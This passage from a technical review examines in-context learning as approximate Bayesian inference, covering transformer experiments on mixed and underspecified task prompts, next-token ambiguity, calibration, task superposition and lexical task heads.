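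Wakayama and Suzuki stress how quickly the transformer approaches the predictor that is given the family, but their figures also show a remaining gap. At the lowest noise, the exact predictor that is not given the family has only 0.1% of its weight on wrong families after five examples, yet its error is about eight times that of the predictor that is. Even a small weight on wrong families can add substantial error when the families' predictions are far apart. The transformer's error is about 43% higher than that of the exact predictor without the family, so it matches exact inference less closely here than in the two-family test.

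They also proved that the weight on wrong families shrinks exponentially as examples accumulate, provided each new example favours the right family on average. For a fixed degree of separation, the number of examples needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of families. A separate proof bounds the Bayes gap, but only for a simplified transformer that gives every example equal attention. Neither result carries over easily to text, where the number of patterns has no clear limit and many patterns barely differ.

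### Functions outside the training mixture

Exact inference can only choose among the tasks in its prior, the distribution it starts from. *Pretraining Data Mixtures Enable Narrow Model Selection Capabilities in Transformer Models* (Yadlowsky, Doshi and Tripuraneni, 2023) tested what a transformer does with functions outside that prior.

They first trained a transformer on an equal mixture of dense linear functions, in which all 20 coefficients can be non-zero, and sparse ones, in which only two are. Given 16 examples from either family, it did about as well as a transformer trained on that family alone. They then tested it on functions with other numbers of non-zero coefficients. When about four were non-zero, its predictions fell between those of the two single-family transformers.

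An exact predictor's weighted average would not give in-between predictions here. No function with two non-zero coefficients can pass through 16 noise-free points from a typical function with four, so the sparse family's weight should be zero. The transformer seems to have learned to switch gradually between the families, whereas exact inference switches abruptly. The diffusion models that drew samples between peaks had a similar fault.

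Yadlowsky and colleagues next tested whether transformers can combine function families in general. They trained one on straight lines and sine-type waves, and it handled each family well. When the examples came from a weighted sum of a line and a wave, its predictions were reasonable only if one dominated. If both contributed substantially, the predictions were erratic and followed neither the examples nor any obvious average. Predictions also failed for waves with extreme frequencies, which made up only about 100 of the roughly one billion training examples.

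This limits the Bayesian account more than it refutes it. If the prior contains only lines and waves, noise-free examples from their sum have zero probability under both, so the posterior is undefined. But users of large language models often write prompts that don't exactly fit any single pattern from training, and the Bayesian account doesn't predict what happens then. The output might be erratic, which is neither a mixture nor a collapse. It is unclear how often large models receive prompts comparable to the sum of a line and a wave, since nobody has a list of their training tasks or a definition of a sum of two writing tasks.

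### When the training tasks are numerous

A more direct challenge comes from Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023), in *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*. They trained each transformer on a fixed set of linear functions with eight coefficients each, and varied the size of the set between transformers. They compared the transformers with the exact predictor, which, as in the two-line example, averages all the functions in the set, weighting each by how well it fits the examples. They also compared them with ridge regression, a standard method that fits a linear function while penalising large coefficients. Ridge regression is also an exact Bayesian predictor when the coefficients are drawn from a bell curve, which allows values that never occurred in training.

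With up to about 64 training functions, the transformer behaved like the exact predictor for its training set, doing well on those functions and poorly on new ones. With more functions, it moved toward ridge regression. It then did much better than the exact predictor on new functions and slightly worse on the training functions.

Insufficient training might explain this, so Raventós and colleagues also increased the amount of data while keeping the set of functions fixed. More data brought the transformer closer to the exact predictor for its training set below a threshold between 16,384 and 32,768 functions, and closer to ridge regression above it. Larger transformers have a higher threshold, and weight decay, a penalty on large weights, lowers it, so this range can't serve as an estimate for large language models.

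They call the behaviour above the threshold non-Bayesian. That is true relative to the tasks the transformer saw, but the behaviour fits Bayesian inference with a broader prior, and this changes how the model handles ambiguity. In the earlier two-line case, with one example at x = 1, y = 2, a predictor limited to the slopes 2 and −2 answers 4.57. A predictor that allows any slope, and whose prior is a bell curve with the same mean and variance as those two slopes, estimates the slope as 1 and answers 3. If each gave a full distribution, the first would have peaks around 6 and −6. The broader prior would merge these into one wide peak centred on 3, so its most probable answer would be one that neither training task gives.

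A transformer trained on only two tasks should keep them separate. The result matters for patterns that have many close variants in training, because a model may learn the range that contains them without retaining the individual cases. The distribution of tasks matters as well as their number. Azizian and Hasan (2026), in *How Does the Pretraining Distribution Shape In-Context Learning?*, found that a training distribution with more extreme tasks helps a model select the right task when conditions change, but makes it generalise worse when training data are limited.

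### Memorising and generalising at once

Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, combined the two kinds of behaviour in one model. Their *memorising predictor* assumes that the task is one of those in the training set. Their *generalising predictor* assumes that it could be any task from the wider distribution that produced the training set. They describe a transformer's output as a weighted average:

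output = w · memorising prediction + (1 − w) · generalising prediction

Each prediction is already an average over tasks, so the formula takes an average of averages. If w were 0.5 in the example above, the answer would be about 3.8, halfway between 4.57 and 3.

The weight w depends on the number of training tasks and the amount of training. The memorising predictor fits the training data better, but it has to store every task, so it becomes more complex as tasks are added. Wurgaft and colleagues assume that networks start with simple solutions and move to more complex ones only as evidence for them accumulates. With an intermediate number of tasks, a transformer should therefore generalise early in training and memorise later. Panwar and colleagues had already seen this with 128 to 2,048 linear functions, where transformers first matched ridge regression and then moved away from it. Under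 the theory, the time before this switch should also grow more than proportionally with the number of tasks, and the new experiments showed this.

Wurgaft and colleagues tested the formula on linear regression, a classification task, and a task with balls and urns. They measured whether each transformer's output was closer to the memorising or the generalising prediction, and found two clear regions. Memorising dominated when there were few tasks, and generalising dominated when there were many. Their theory has three adjustable numbers and doesn't use the transformer's internal weights. It predicted outputs almost perfectly throughout training, including under conditions they hadn't used to fit those numbers.

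The formula offers an explanation for why two models with the same architecture can respond differently to the same ambiguous prompt after different amounts of training. However, a good fit to the outputs doesn't show that the network contains two separate predictors and averages them. No one can yet apply the formula to a large language model either, because both predictions require an exact description of the tasks.

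The urns come closest to language modelling, because the transformer outputs a probability for each kind of ball instead of a single number. In a small version, one urn has 90% red balls and the other 10%, and the first ball drawn is red. The memorising predictor gives the first urn a weight of 0.9, so its probability that the next ball is red is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82. The generalising predictor starts with every proportion of red equally likely, which gives 0.67. As with words, averaging these probabilities only changes how often each colour comes up.

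The actual experiment used few kinds of ball, and training does not always work as well with discrete outputs. Yadlowsky and colleagues tried to repeat their lines-and-waves experiment using tokens, dividing the range of outputs into intervals and treating each interval as a word. The model's loss did not fall by much, even after long training.

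## Why spread-out next-token distributions are hard to learn

Most of the small transformers described so far predicted a single number, but a language model has to give a probability to every token in its vocabulary. *Language models suffer from a curse of ambiguity* (Zucchet, Lee and Linderman, 2026) argues that a network learns these probabilities less accurately when the probability after a given text is spread over more tokens.

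Their "ambiguity" is about which token comes next, rather than which behaviour pattern to follow. "The cat sat on the" leaves little doubt about the pattern, but "mat", "floor" and "couch" are all reasonable next words. A prompt that can only be followed by "Yes sir" or "Nah mate" is ambiguous between patterns but has just two possible next words.

### A simplified output layer

A transformer predicts the next token in two stages. Most of the network turns the text so far, called the context, into an embedding of h numbers. The last layer stores h numbers for each of the d tokens in the vocabulary, and it scores each token by multiplying that token's numbers by the embedding, entry by entry, and adding up the products. The softmax function then takes the exponential of every score and rescales the results so they sum to one.

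Zucchet and colleagues analysed this last layer on its own. In their simplified data, each context has k correct next tokens, drawn at random from the vocabulary, each with probability 1/k. When k = 1, the next token is fully predictable. For real text, where the options are not equally likely, they use the effective support size instead of k. They identify four reasons why a larger k makes learning harder. The simple formulas below hold when k is much smaller than d.

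### Storage and embedding size

The first cause is limited storage. One simple way to store a context is to adjust the layer's weights so that the context's embedding raises the scores of its k correct tokens. But random embeddings overlap slightly, so each embedding also shifts the scores of tokens that are correct for other contexts. The overlap between two embeddings has variance 1/h. Another context interferes with a given token's score mainly if that token is correct for that other context, which has probability k/d. The interference from n stored contexts therefore has a variance of about nk/(hd). Keeping it below a fixed level limits n to a constant times hd/k, so a context with ten correct tokens uses as much capacity as ten contexts with one each.

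Zucchet and colleagues proved that no other choice of weights does better by more than logarithmic factors. They also trained a layer with h = d = 128 and counted the contexts it could store while ranking the correct tokens first in at least 99% of cases. It stored 1,028 contexts at k = 4 and 385 at k = 16. Greater ambiguity therefore reduced the trained layer's capacity 2.7-fold, somewhat less than the fourfold drop the formula predicts.

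The second cause is the size of the embedding. Even if the rest of the network could supply any embedding, the last layer can represent every possible set of k equally likely tokens only if h is at least 2k. Polynomials show why 2k is enough. The tokens can lie along a curve so that the score of the token at position t is a polynomial in t of degree h. The polynomial −(t − a)²(t − b)² is zero at a and b and negative everywhere else, so the tokens at a and b tie for the highest score. Multiplying all scores by a large number then pushes the other probabilities toward zero. Two correct tokens need degree 4, and k correct tokens need degree 2k. With fewer dimensions, some sets of k tokens cannot tie for the highest score, provided the vocabulary has at least 2k + 2 tokens.

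This result refines an older idea, the *softmax bottleneck*. Yang and colleagues showed in 2018 that representing every possible distribution generally takes an embedding about as large as the vocabulary. In *Softmax Bottleneck Makes Language Models Unable to Represent Multi-mode Word Distributions* (2022), Chang and McCallum identified a specific failure. As Zucchet and colleagues summarise it, a single embedding cannot give high probability to several words if their positions surround those of interfering words.

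Suppose the embeddings of four words form a square, with "sir" and "mate" at opposite corners and "madam" and "friend" at the other two. The scores of "sir" and "mate" then always have the same sum as the scores of "madam" and "friend", whatever the context embedding. After the softmax, the product of the first two probabilities equals the product of the other two. If the right answer is "sir" half the time and "mate" half the time, the best the layer can do is give all four words 25%, which puts half the probability on words that should never appear.

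Four dimensions are enough to avoid this for any pair of words. OLMo-2 13B, an openly available model, has embeddings with 5,120 dimensions, so the 2k requirement would not constrain it until k exceeded 2,560. But the theorem shows only that a suitable arrangement of words exists, and training may produce a different one. The polynomial construction also requires extremely precise embeddings. To tolerate small errors, Zucchet and colleagues place the words at random positions, which requires h to grow in proportion to k · log(d/k). Even then, the error the layer can tolerate shrinks in proportion to 1/√k.

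### Slow learning and sampling noise

The third cause is slow learning. Training changes each token's score in proportion to the difference between its target probability and its current one. At the start, each of the d tokens has a probability of 1/d, so the score of each of the k correct tokens rises at a rate of 1/k − 1/d, or about 1/k. The KL divergence from the target starts at ln(d/k) and at first falls by about t/k after a training time t. A context with many correct tokens starts with a lower divergence, because the even initial distribution is closer to its target, but the divergence falls more slowly. Late in training, the divergence is about k/t, so it falls at the same relative pace for every context but at any given time is ten times as high for k = 10 as for k = 1.

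These formulas assume that training reveals the full target distribution, but real text reveals only one token at a time. This is the fourth cause. If "Yes" and "Nah" are equally likely, each "Yes" in the data raises the score of "Yes" and lowers that of "Nah", although both are correct. The scores keep scattering around their average, and the loss keeps pulling them back. In the long run, the two effects balance and leave an extra divergence of

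η · (k − 1) / (4k)

where η is the learning rate, which sets the size of each update. The main text of the paper gives (k − 1)/4k, which is the value for η = 1.

For k = 2 and η = 1, the typical error turns an even split into about 73% and 27%. At η = 0.1, the split is about 58% and 42%. The extra divergence never exceeds η/4, and it disappears if the learning rate falls to zero slowly enough. The derivation assumes plain gradient descent with small updates, so the values for η = 1 are only rough, and the formula doesn't directly apply to the learning rates of other training methods.

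| Quantity | k = 1 | k = 2 | k = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contexts the layer can store, relative to k = 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| Embedding dimensions needed for exact representation | 2 | 4 | 20 |
| Early learning speed, relative to k = 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| Late loss at the same training time, relative to k = 1 | 1 | 2 | 10 |
| Noise floor at η = 1 (nats) | 0 | 0.125 | 0.225 |
| Noise floor at η = 0.1 (nats) | 0 | 0.0125 | 0.0225 |

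Increasing the number of correct tokens, k, from one to two raises the noise floor to half its maximum, while the other difficulties keep growing in proportion to k.

Part of the difficulty is purely statistical. Any learner needs more data when there are more correct tokens, even one that only counts how often each token follows a context. Seeing all k correct tokens at least once takes an average of 3 random draws for k = 2 and about 29 for k = 10.

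### Tests on transformers

Zucchet and colleagues needed text with known next-word probabilities to test whether whole transformers behave like the isolated layer. They took the 2,000 most frequent words in TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories, and counted which words followed each pair of words. They generated text from these counts, so the correct distribution depended only on the previous two words. This gave about 1.1 million contexts. Their standard model was a 4-layer transformer with 4 million parameters, trained on about 100 million words.

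Among contexts that appeared equally often in training, the transformer's error grew with the effective support size. It systematically gave probability to words that never followed the context, so its output had more entropy than the real distribution. If a model keeps the correct words in the right relative proportions, a divergence of 0.5 nats means 39% of its probability is on wrong words.

Zucchet and colleagues then changed one part of the setup at a time. More parameters or longer training reduced the error by a similar factor at every level of ambiguity. A larger embedding, or training on the full distribution instead of one sampled word at a time, mainly helped with ambiguous contexts and barely changed the error in predictable ones. This fits the theory, except that they found no trace of the slow early phase, presumably because even their shortest run had already passed it. The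 benefit of training on the full distribution can't be attributed only to removing the noise floor, because it also removes the statistical problem of rarely seen words.

Nobody knows the correct next-token distribution for real text, so Zucchet and colleagues used OLMo-2 13B's predictions as a stand-in and measured how far those of the smaller OLMo-2 1B diverged from them. They compared the two base models on 100,000 passages of 512 tokens each, about 51 million contexts in total. They estimated how common each context was by counting how many others had similar embeddings.

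The two models' predictions again differed more where OLMo-2 13B spread its probability over more tokens. Within groups of similarly common contexts, the effective support size explained up to 37% of the variation in the logarithm of the divergence, and a count of the tokens above a small probability threshold explained up to 68%. The relationship was weaker for contexts of intermediate frequency. OLMo-2 7B's predictions were closer to the 13B model's than the 1B model's were, and the improvement was largest in common contexts with few likely next tokens.

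This is weaker evidence than the test with known probabilities, because a model could agree with a larger one by sharing its errors. The frequency estimate is also unreliable for rare contexts. When Zucchet and colleagues checked it on the generated text, its correlation with the true frequency was 0.86 if every position in the text counted equally, but only 0.30 if every distinct context did.

Real text also has structure that the theory leaves out. The 1B and 13B models agreed closely on some rare contexts, often because the passage already contained the same words. In 61% of these cases, the previous token had appeared earlier in the passage, followed by the same next token, compared with 11% elsewhere. Copying from the passage lets a model predict the next token accurately even if it hasn't stored the context in its weights.

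### Calibration of meanings and tokens

A model could misjudge individual contexts and still be right on average. In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) tested a kind of average accuracy called calibration. They sampled 50 answers to each question at T = 1 and grouped those with the same meaning, so that "Paris" and "It's Paris" counted as one answer. They defined the model's confidence as the largest group's share of the answers. A model is calibrated if, among questions where its confidence is 70%, the largest group is correct 70% of the time.

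Next-token training does not explicitly require calibration, but Nakkiran and colleagues explain why it might produce it. Suppose a model has 70% confidence in its largest group of answers on some questions, but that group is correct on only 60% of them. Making those answers less likely whenever the confidence is 70% would then reduce the training loss. They proved that a model is perfectly calibrated exactly when no correction of this kind can reduce the loss. They assume, without a full proof, that training finds such corrections when they are easy to learn. For that, the network must be able to predict the spread of its answers from the question alone, which is harder when the answer depends on a long chain of reasoning.

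Researchers ran more than 650 evaluations on trivia and mathematics questions, using models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. Nearly all base models were well calibrated when they answered in a word or a sentence, and larger models were no better calibrated than smaller ones. When base models reasoned step by step about mathematics, they became underconfident. On school-level problems, their most common answer was almost always correct, but it made up well below 100% of the samples. Some kinds of post-training also worsened calibration. A version of Mistral-7B trained on example answers was better calibrated than one also trained on preferences between answers.

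Good calibration on these questions suggests that sampling noise causes little harm there. Such noise would tend to make a model overconfident, because whichever answer the noise inflated would count as the model's top answer. But the test does not show whether a model has the right proportions for each prompt. Suppose half the prompts should give a 90/10 split between two answers and the other half a 50/50 split. A model that always gives 70/30 would pass, because its top answer is correct 70% of the time on average, yet its proportions would be wrong on every prompt. The test also does not measure how the model divides the remaining 30%, which could go to a rival pattern or to hybrids.

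*Sampling More, Getting Less* uses the word calibration differently. A model has *order calibration* if it ranks every valid next token above every invalid one. It has *shape calibration* if each token's probability is proportional to the number of valid outputs that begin with it. For example, a model with shape calibration that is asked to name a random US state should make all fifty equally likely.

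The 14 models tested often failed both to rank valid tokens above invalid ones and to spread probability evenly among the valid ones. In a story that began with "In", Qwen3.5-35B ranked "Obsidian" 201st and "Darth" about 35,000th, and both led to coherent stories. A fragment ranked 208th produced "Ineeded to write a story, so I did." Any cutoff low enough to include "Darth" would also include the fragment. When Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct named US states, it ranked valid tokens ahead of invalid ones but gave the valid ones very unequal probabilities. Raising the temperature evened these out but also made invalid answers more likely.

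Uneven probabilities compound over a long output. *Sampling More, Getting Less* proves a bound for models whose probabilities fall by a constant factor from each rank to the next. If such a model almost always produces valid outputs, then after m steps where more than one token is valid, its effective support size is at most about 2⁻ᵐ times the number of valid outputs, or about 0.1% of them after ten such steps.

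These results agree with Zucchet and colleagues' finding that models give too much probability to unsuitable tokens. They differ on the suitable tokens, because the models in *Sampling More, Getting Less* concentrated probability on too few of them. Most of those models had been post-trained, and the paper does not establish which stage of training caused the concentration. It also measures models against equal probabilities, which differ from the frequencies in the training data. People who pick a random digit or state have favourites, so a base model that reproduced their choices exactly would fail the test.

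### Wrong proportions or hybrids

These results suggest that a base model approximately reproduces the proportions in its data. It should do best when a context is common and has few likely continuations, and worse when a context is rare or has many likely continuations. Even a model that is well calibrated on average can make large errors on individual prompts.

The causes of the curse lead to different kinds of error. Sampling noise moves probability only among the correct tokens, so it produces a mixture in the wrong proportions but no hybrids. In the two-word example, it might change the shares of "Yes" and "Nah" from 60/40 to 65/35, but "sir" would still follow "Yes". Limited storage, small embeddings and unfinished training can also move probability to tokens that should not appear. The output may then begin with a word from neither pattern or, if the error occurs after "Yes", become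 "Yes mate".

The theory predicts larger errors at the first word, where two tokens are correct, than at the second, where only one is. For patterns this simple, wrong proportions should therefore be more common than hybrids. Hybrids become more likely as answers get longer. If the model puts 1% of the probability on stray tokens at each step, about 63% of 100-token outputs will contain at least one. A stray token makes a hybrid only if it is typical of a rival pattern. Such a token can also shift the posterior weights toward that pattern, so that the model continues in it.

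In the simplified theory, leaked probability spreads over the whole vocabulary, so little of it would go to a rival pattern's words. But real networks give similar contexts similar embeddings, so a formal reply may be more likely to pick up words from a casual reply to the same question. Zucchet and colleagues measured how much probability leaked, but not whether it went to a rival pattern's words.

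## Prompts whose examples fit more than one task

Users often specify a task with examples, which can leave the task unclear in two ways. A *mixed prompt* contains examples of several tasks. The prompt "France → Paris; Japan → Asia; Kenya →" pairs one country with its capital and another with its continent, so "Nairobi" and "Africa" are both reasonable answers. In an *underspecified prompt*, every example fits the same two tasks. In "[2, 5] → 2; [4, 3] → 4; [1, 6] →", each answer is both the first number in its list and the even one, so the next answer could be 1 or 6.

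In an underspecified prompt, every example is equally probable under both tasks. The posterior weights therefore stay at their starting values however many examples the prompt has, just as an example at x = 0 didn't help distinguish the two lines. The model's answer then shows which task it follows by default.

No single task explains all the examples in a mixed prompt, so the prediction depends on what a learner assumes about the exceptions. Suppose 12 examples give capitals and 8 give continents. One learner assumes that the prompt has a single task and that 10% of examples follow the other task by mistake. Each capital multiplies the odds in favour of the capital task by 9 and each continent divides them by 9, so the four extra capitals make this learner nearly certain that the task is capitals, with odds of 6,561 to 1. Another learner assumes that each example has its own randomly chosen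 task, and estimates the proportions. If it starts with all proportions equally likely, it gives a 13/22 (59%) probability that the next answer is a capital.

### Probability divided among several tasks

Xiong, Cai and colleagues (2024), in *Everything Everywhere All at Once*, gave GPT-3.5 Turbo, Llama-3 70B and Qwen-1.5 72B prompts that mixed examples of different tasks. Each prompt had 20 examples of every task in random order, followed by a new input. For each of four sets of tasks, they wrote 100 prompts and recorded the probability of each task's correct answer. They call a model's ability to perform several tasks at once, by assigning probability to the correct answers for more than one task, *task superposition*.

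| Tasks in the prompt | Correct answers to a sample input | Main result |
|---|---|---|
| Add two numbers, answering in digits, English, French or Spanish | 91+83: "174", "one hundred and seventy-four" and so on | Llama-3 favoured digits and Qwen-1.5 favoured English; GPT-3.5 had no strong preference |
| Give a country's capital, its continent, or its name in capital letters | Kenya: "Nairobi", "Africa", "KENYA" | GPT-3.5 strongly favoured the capital |
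| Copy the first number, copy the second, or add them | 5@7: "5", "7", "12" | Irrelevant answers had very little probability |
| Give a word's first or last letter, in lower or upper case | table: "t", "T", "e", "E" | Last letters had almost no probability, and irrelevant answers had a lot |

In all four sets, each model gave substantial probability to the answers of at least two tasks, but the probabilities did not closely match the equal split of examples among the tasks. For 91+83, Llama-3 70B gave the four correct answers 52%, 22%, 13% and 11%, where an exact match would be 25% each. The total variation distance between the two distributions is 0.29.

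A task's answer can have a low probability because the model does the task poorly, even if the task's weight is not low. If a model gives the last-letter task a weight of 25% but finds the right letter only one time in ten, the mixture formula gives that letter a probability of only 2.5%. The results for last letters may reflect poor spelling more than a preference for first letters.

Xiong and colleagues also trained a small GPT-2 model with 86 million parameters, so that they knew exactly what was in its training data. Each input was a string of eight characters, and the eight tasks were to return the first character, the second, and so on. Every training prompt demonstrated only one task. They then tested the model on prompts that mixed examples of returning the second character and returning the sixth, in varying proportions. The output probabilities followed the proportions of the examples,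 so when the examples were evenly split, each task's answer got a probability of about half. They found similar behaviour when they trained on ten addition tasks and mixed examples of adding 2 and adding 6.

The results from uneven splits favour the learner that estimates proportions over the other learner described above. An even split would not distinguish them, since both would answer 50/50. The result is surprising because the training prompts never contained a mixture of tasks. The outputs stayed orderly here, whereas the transformers that Yadlowsky and colleagues tested on sums of lines and waves could become erratic when no training task fitted the prompt.

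Xiong and colleagues present superposition as support for the view that in-context learning is Bayesian inference. The outputs do look like a weighted sum over tasks, but in the small model the weights behave more like a tally of the examples than like the probability that one task explains the whole prompt. They also prove that a seven-layer transformer can keep such a tally by checking each example against every task, averaging the matches, and using the averages to weight the tasks' predictions. The proof shows that suitable parameters exist, but not that training finds them.

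One experiment tested the effect of size by comparing Qwen-1.5 models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters. Each prompt had 60 examples of six operations on a two-digit number: copying it, negating it, adding one, subtracting one, doubling it and squaring it. The examples were divided among the operations either equally or in one of two uneven ways. Larger models generally had more of the six correct answers among their six most probable outputs. The 7B and 14B models also gave the answers probabilities close to the proportions of the examples, as measured by KL divergence. Better arithmetic may explain part of this improvement, because a model that cannot square a two-digit number will not give the square a high probability, whatever weight it gives the task.

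### Task vectors and their averages

A model's internal state offers another way to study mixed prompts. Hendel and colleagues showed in 2023 that a *task vector*, a list of numbers taken from inside the network, can stand in for the examples in a prompt. Xiong and colleagues computed one for each task in Llama-3 8B as follows:

1. They wrote 100 prompts, each with 60 examples of the same task and a new input.
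2. They recorded the network's internal numbers at the last token before the answer, and averaged them over the prompts. They did this separately for each layer.
3. They inserted each layer's average into the network while it processed an input without examples, and kept the average from the layer where this most often produced the right answer.

If the model performs the task after the insertion, the vector must carry information about which task to perform. The best layer was the 14th for copying and adding numbers, and the 19th for translating them into French, German or Italian.

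Next, they extracted vectors from mixed prompts and plotted them on a two-dimensional map with the single-task vectors. A prompt with equal numbers of examples of all three tasks gave a vector near the middle, and a prompt with examples of only two gave a vector roughly on the line between those two tasks. The map shows only two directions, chosen to separate the tasks, so vectors that lie between the tasks there could still differ from them in other ways.

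A stronger test changed the model's internal state directly. Xiong and colleagues combined two task vectors in a weighted average,

V = λ · V₁ + (1 − λ) · V₂

and inserted V while the model processed an input without examples. The model then divided its probability between the two tasks' answers, and the division changed with λ. Averaging the vectors is therefore enough to produce superposition. But it gave more probability to irrelevant answers than real mixed prompts did, and the tasks' probabilities followed λ less closely. For German and Italian, irrelevant answers together had a large probability, although the two correct translations were usually still the two likeliest outputs. Xiong and colleagues conclude that averaged vectors don't fully explain superposition.

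One possible reason is that averaging internal vectors differs from averaging probabilities. If the later layers were linear, the average of two vectors would give each token the average of its two scores. The softmax would then turn these scores into the multiplicative mixture that Kawamura and colleagues observed with soft tokens. As in the earlier example with "Well", such a mixture can give a word more probability than either pattern does, which could raise the share of irrelevant answers. Real layers are not linear, and nobody has tested this explanation on task vectors.

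### Separate answers after the first token

A vector between two tasks need not produce an answer that blends them. Xiong and colleagues scored each complete answer separately, multiplying the probability of its first token by the probability of each later token given the correct tokens before it. Their results therefore show how the model divided probability among complete answers. A user who sampled repeatedly at T = 1 would get a mixture across samples, with "174" on some runs and "one hundred and seventy-four" on others.

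The scores also put an upper limit on the share of hybrid answers. An answer such as "one hundred soixante-quatorze", which starts in English and ends in French, would count as irrelevant. In the Llama-3 example, the four correct answers had 98% of the probability, so hybrids could make up at most 2% of outputs.

The paper also describes a model that combines addition and translation by writing a sum in another language. The prompts already contained examples of this, such as "33+13 → quarante-six", so the model could follow them as a single task without inventing the combination.

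After the first token, the model tends to continue with only one task. Xiong and colleagues call this "generation collapse" and treat it as a limitation, because they hope to use several answers from the same computation. This follows from the mixture formula, because once the answer begins with "one", the French, Spanish and digit tasks lose nearly all their weight, just as "Yes" ruled out the casual pattern in the two-word example. Generation collapse is not mode collapse, because another run can still begin with a different token and follow a different task.

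### Early tests with underspecified examples

Underspecified prompts give no evidence for one task over another, unlike mixed prompts, which give evidence for several. *Task Ambiguity in Humans and Language Models* (Tamkin, Handa and colleagues, 2022) introduced AmbiBench, a test built from sentences with two features. For example, "The duck is in the canyon" mentions an animal and an outdoor location. The task was to label a sentence X or Y according to one of its features. Each prompt contained one example of each label, and either feature could explain those labels. The prompt also included an instruction that either named the correct feature or replaced its name with "[category withheld]".

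When the instruction didn't name the feature, people and many models scored about 50%. They could have been guessing, or they could have favoured one feature by default. Someone who always labelled by negation would be right whenever negation was the intended feature, and wrong whenever the competing feature was intended and the two disagreed. People scored 100% when negation was the intended feature, even without an informative instruction. When the instruction named the feature, people were almost perfect, and two large OpenAI models trained with human feedback came close. The other models did poorly.

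Tamkin and colleagues also tested prompts that contained up to 20 examples and didn't name the feature. If the two features vary independently, each example after the first has a 50% chance of showing which one determines the label, so only about 6% of prompts are still ambiguous after five examples. The best model, text-davinci-002, did better than the human participants, but every model did considerably worse than an exact predictor.

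Fine-tuning davinci, a GPT-3 base model, on only 272 ambiguous prompts from four tasks made it perform as well as text-davinci-002 on two other tasks. Training on similar prompts in which only one feature varied brought no improvement, so the gain came from practice in using examples to decide between features, not from practice with the labelling format.

In *Measuring Inductive Biases of In-Context Learning with Underspecified Demonstrations* (2023), Si, Friedman and colleagues measured defaults more directly. In one prompt, the examples labelled 1 were positive film reviews and those labelled 0 were negative restaurant reviews, so the label could stand for either the sentiment or the subject. They then tested the model on reviews for which the two rules gave different labels, such as positive restaurant reviews. Each prompt had 16 examples, and each experiment used 1,200 test inputs.

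Both davinci and text-davinci-002 strongly favoured sentiment over features such as subject, length or punctuation. For pairs of sentences, the base model, davinci, tended to follow shallow features, such as whether the two sentences shared words, while the instruction-tuned text-davinci-002 followed the meaning, such as whether one sentence implied the other. Neither had a clear default on toxic comments. Post-training can therefore change which task a model follows when the examples fit two, although the two models also differed in their pretraining data.

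Si and colleagues next tried to steer the models toward the alternative feature, the one that the dataset's own labels did not describe. The table shows the share of test inputs on which each model followed that feature, averaged over features and datasets.

| Prompt | davinci | text-davinci-002 |
|---|---|---|
| Underspecified examples only | 46.9% | 30.5% |
| Labels replaced by words that suggest the feature | 62.5% | 54.9% |
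| An instruction to use the feature | 44.5% | 54.7% |
| An explanation after each example | 61.2% | 64.3% |
| Some examples that fit only that feature | 65.5% | 51.6% |

The last row departs most clearly from exact inference. If the examples contain no mistakes, a few that fit only one feature should rule out the other, but text-davinci-002 followed the supported feature on only about half of the inputs. A learner that has a strong default and expects some mislabelled examples could behave this way. The researchers always took the more probable label, so the percentages are shares of inputs, not of runs, and don't show how the model divided its probability on any single input.

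### The first number or the even number

The number lists at the start of this section come from *Shared Lexical Task Representations Explain Behavioral Variability In LLMs* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026). The intended task was to choose the even number. The control prompts used examples such as "[2, 5] → 2" and "[3, 4] → 4", which together rule out choosing the first number. In the ambiguous prompts, the second example became "[4, 3] → 4", which fits both rules. Given the same lists to complete, the model chose the even number 94% of the time with the control prompts and 0% with the ambiguous ones.

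The ambiguous prompt gives no reason to prefer the even number, so a model that chose the first number would follow the examples equally well. Yang and colleagues nevertheless describe the 0% score as a failure caused by ambiguity. The paper doesn't report what the model chose instead, though it was probably the first number. The score is also a poor measure of how strongly the model preferred its default. If the researchers counted only the most likely answer, a slight preference for the first number would produce the same score as a near-certain one.

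None of these tests gave a model credit for asking what the user meant. Si and colleagues compared only the probabilities of the two labels, and the other tests looked for particular answers, so a clarifying question would have counted as wrong or irrelevant. Most of the models are also small or several generations old. The results are therefore weak evidence of how a current assistant would behave, since it could ask a question or give both answers.

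### Attention heads that describe the task

Yang and colleagues looked for signs of the competing tasks in the network's attention heads, the components that carry information from earlier tokens to the current one. Their main model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, has 1,024 heads. To interpret a head, they compared its output with the numbers that the last layer stores for each token and listed the ten tokens with the highest scores.

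For "The capital city of Japan is", some heads gave "cities" and "towns". For a request for an antonym, some gave "opposite" and "reverse". Yang and colleagues call heads that produce these task-describing words *lexical task heads*. They count a head as one if its top ten tokens include a word from a prepared list on at least 10% of a task's prompts. They distinguish these from retrieval heads, whose top tokens include the answer itself, such as "Tokyo".

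Across 17 tasks, an average of 73% of a task's lexical task heads were the same whether the prompt gave instructions or examples. To test whether these heads affect the answer, the researchers recorded their average output on ordinary prompts and inserted it into a bare prompt such as "Japan:". This recovered 10% to 90% of the model's performance, depending on the task. Inserting a stronger version into prompts that had produced wrong answers corrected some of those answers, and more retrieval heads then pointed to the right answer.

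The competing signals were clearest in a task that asks for the maker of a product. One prompt read "Siri: Apple; Hwasong-6: North Korea; Bluesmobile:". North Korea is both the maker of the Hwasong-6 missile and its country, and the model answered "America" instead of "Dodge". Prompts with the ambiguous pair activated fewer of the heads associated with makers, and activated them less strongly, than control prompts with pairs such as "Gmail: Google". They also activated the heads associated with countries more strongly. Yang and colleagues suggest that the country task dilutes the signal for the maker task, so the retrieval heads receive too little direction toward the maker.

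However, this prompt is only partly underspecified. "Siri: Apple" fits the maker task but not the country task, so exact inference between the two would still favour "Dodge". The wrong answer thus resembles the behaviour of text-davinci-002, which often kept to its default when some examples contradicted it.

The number lists gave a similar pattern. Ambiguous prompts activated fewer heads associated with the even number and more heads associated with the first number. This comparison counted heads and did not measure their strength. The heads for the first number gave words such as "first" and "beginning", while those for the even number gave "pair", "two" and "duo". "Pair" is French for "even", but these words could also describe a list of two numbers, so it is less certain that the falling signal represents the even-number task.

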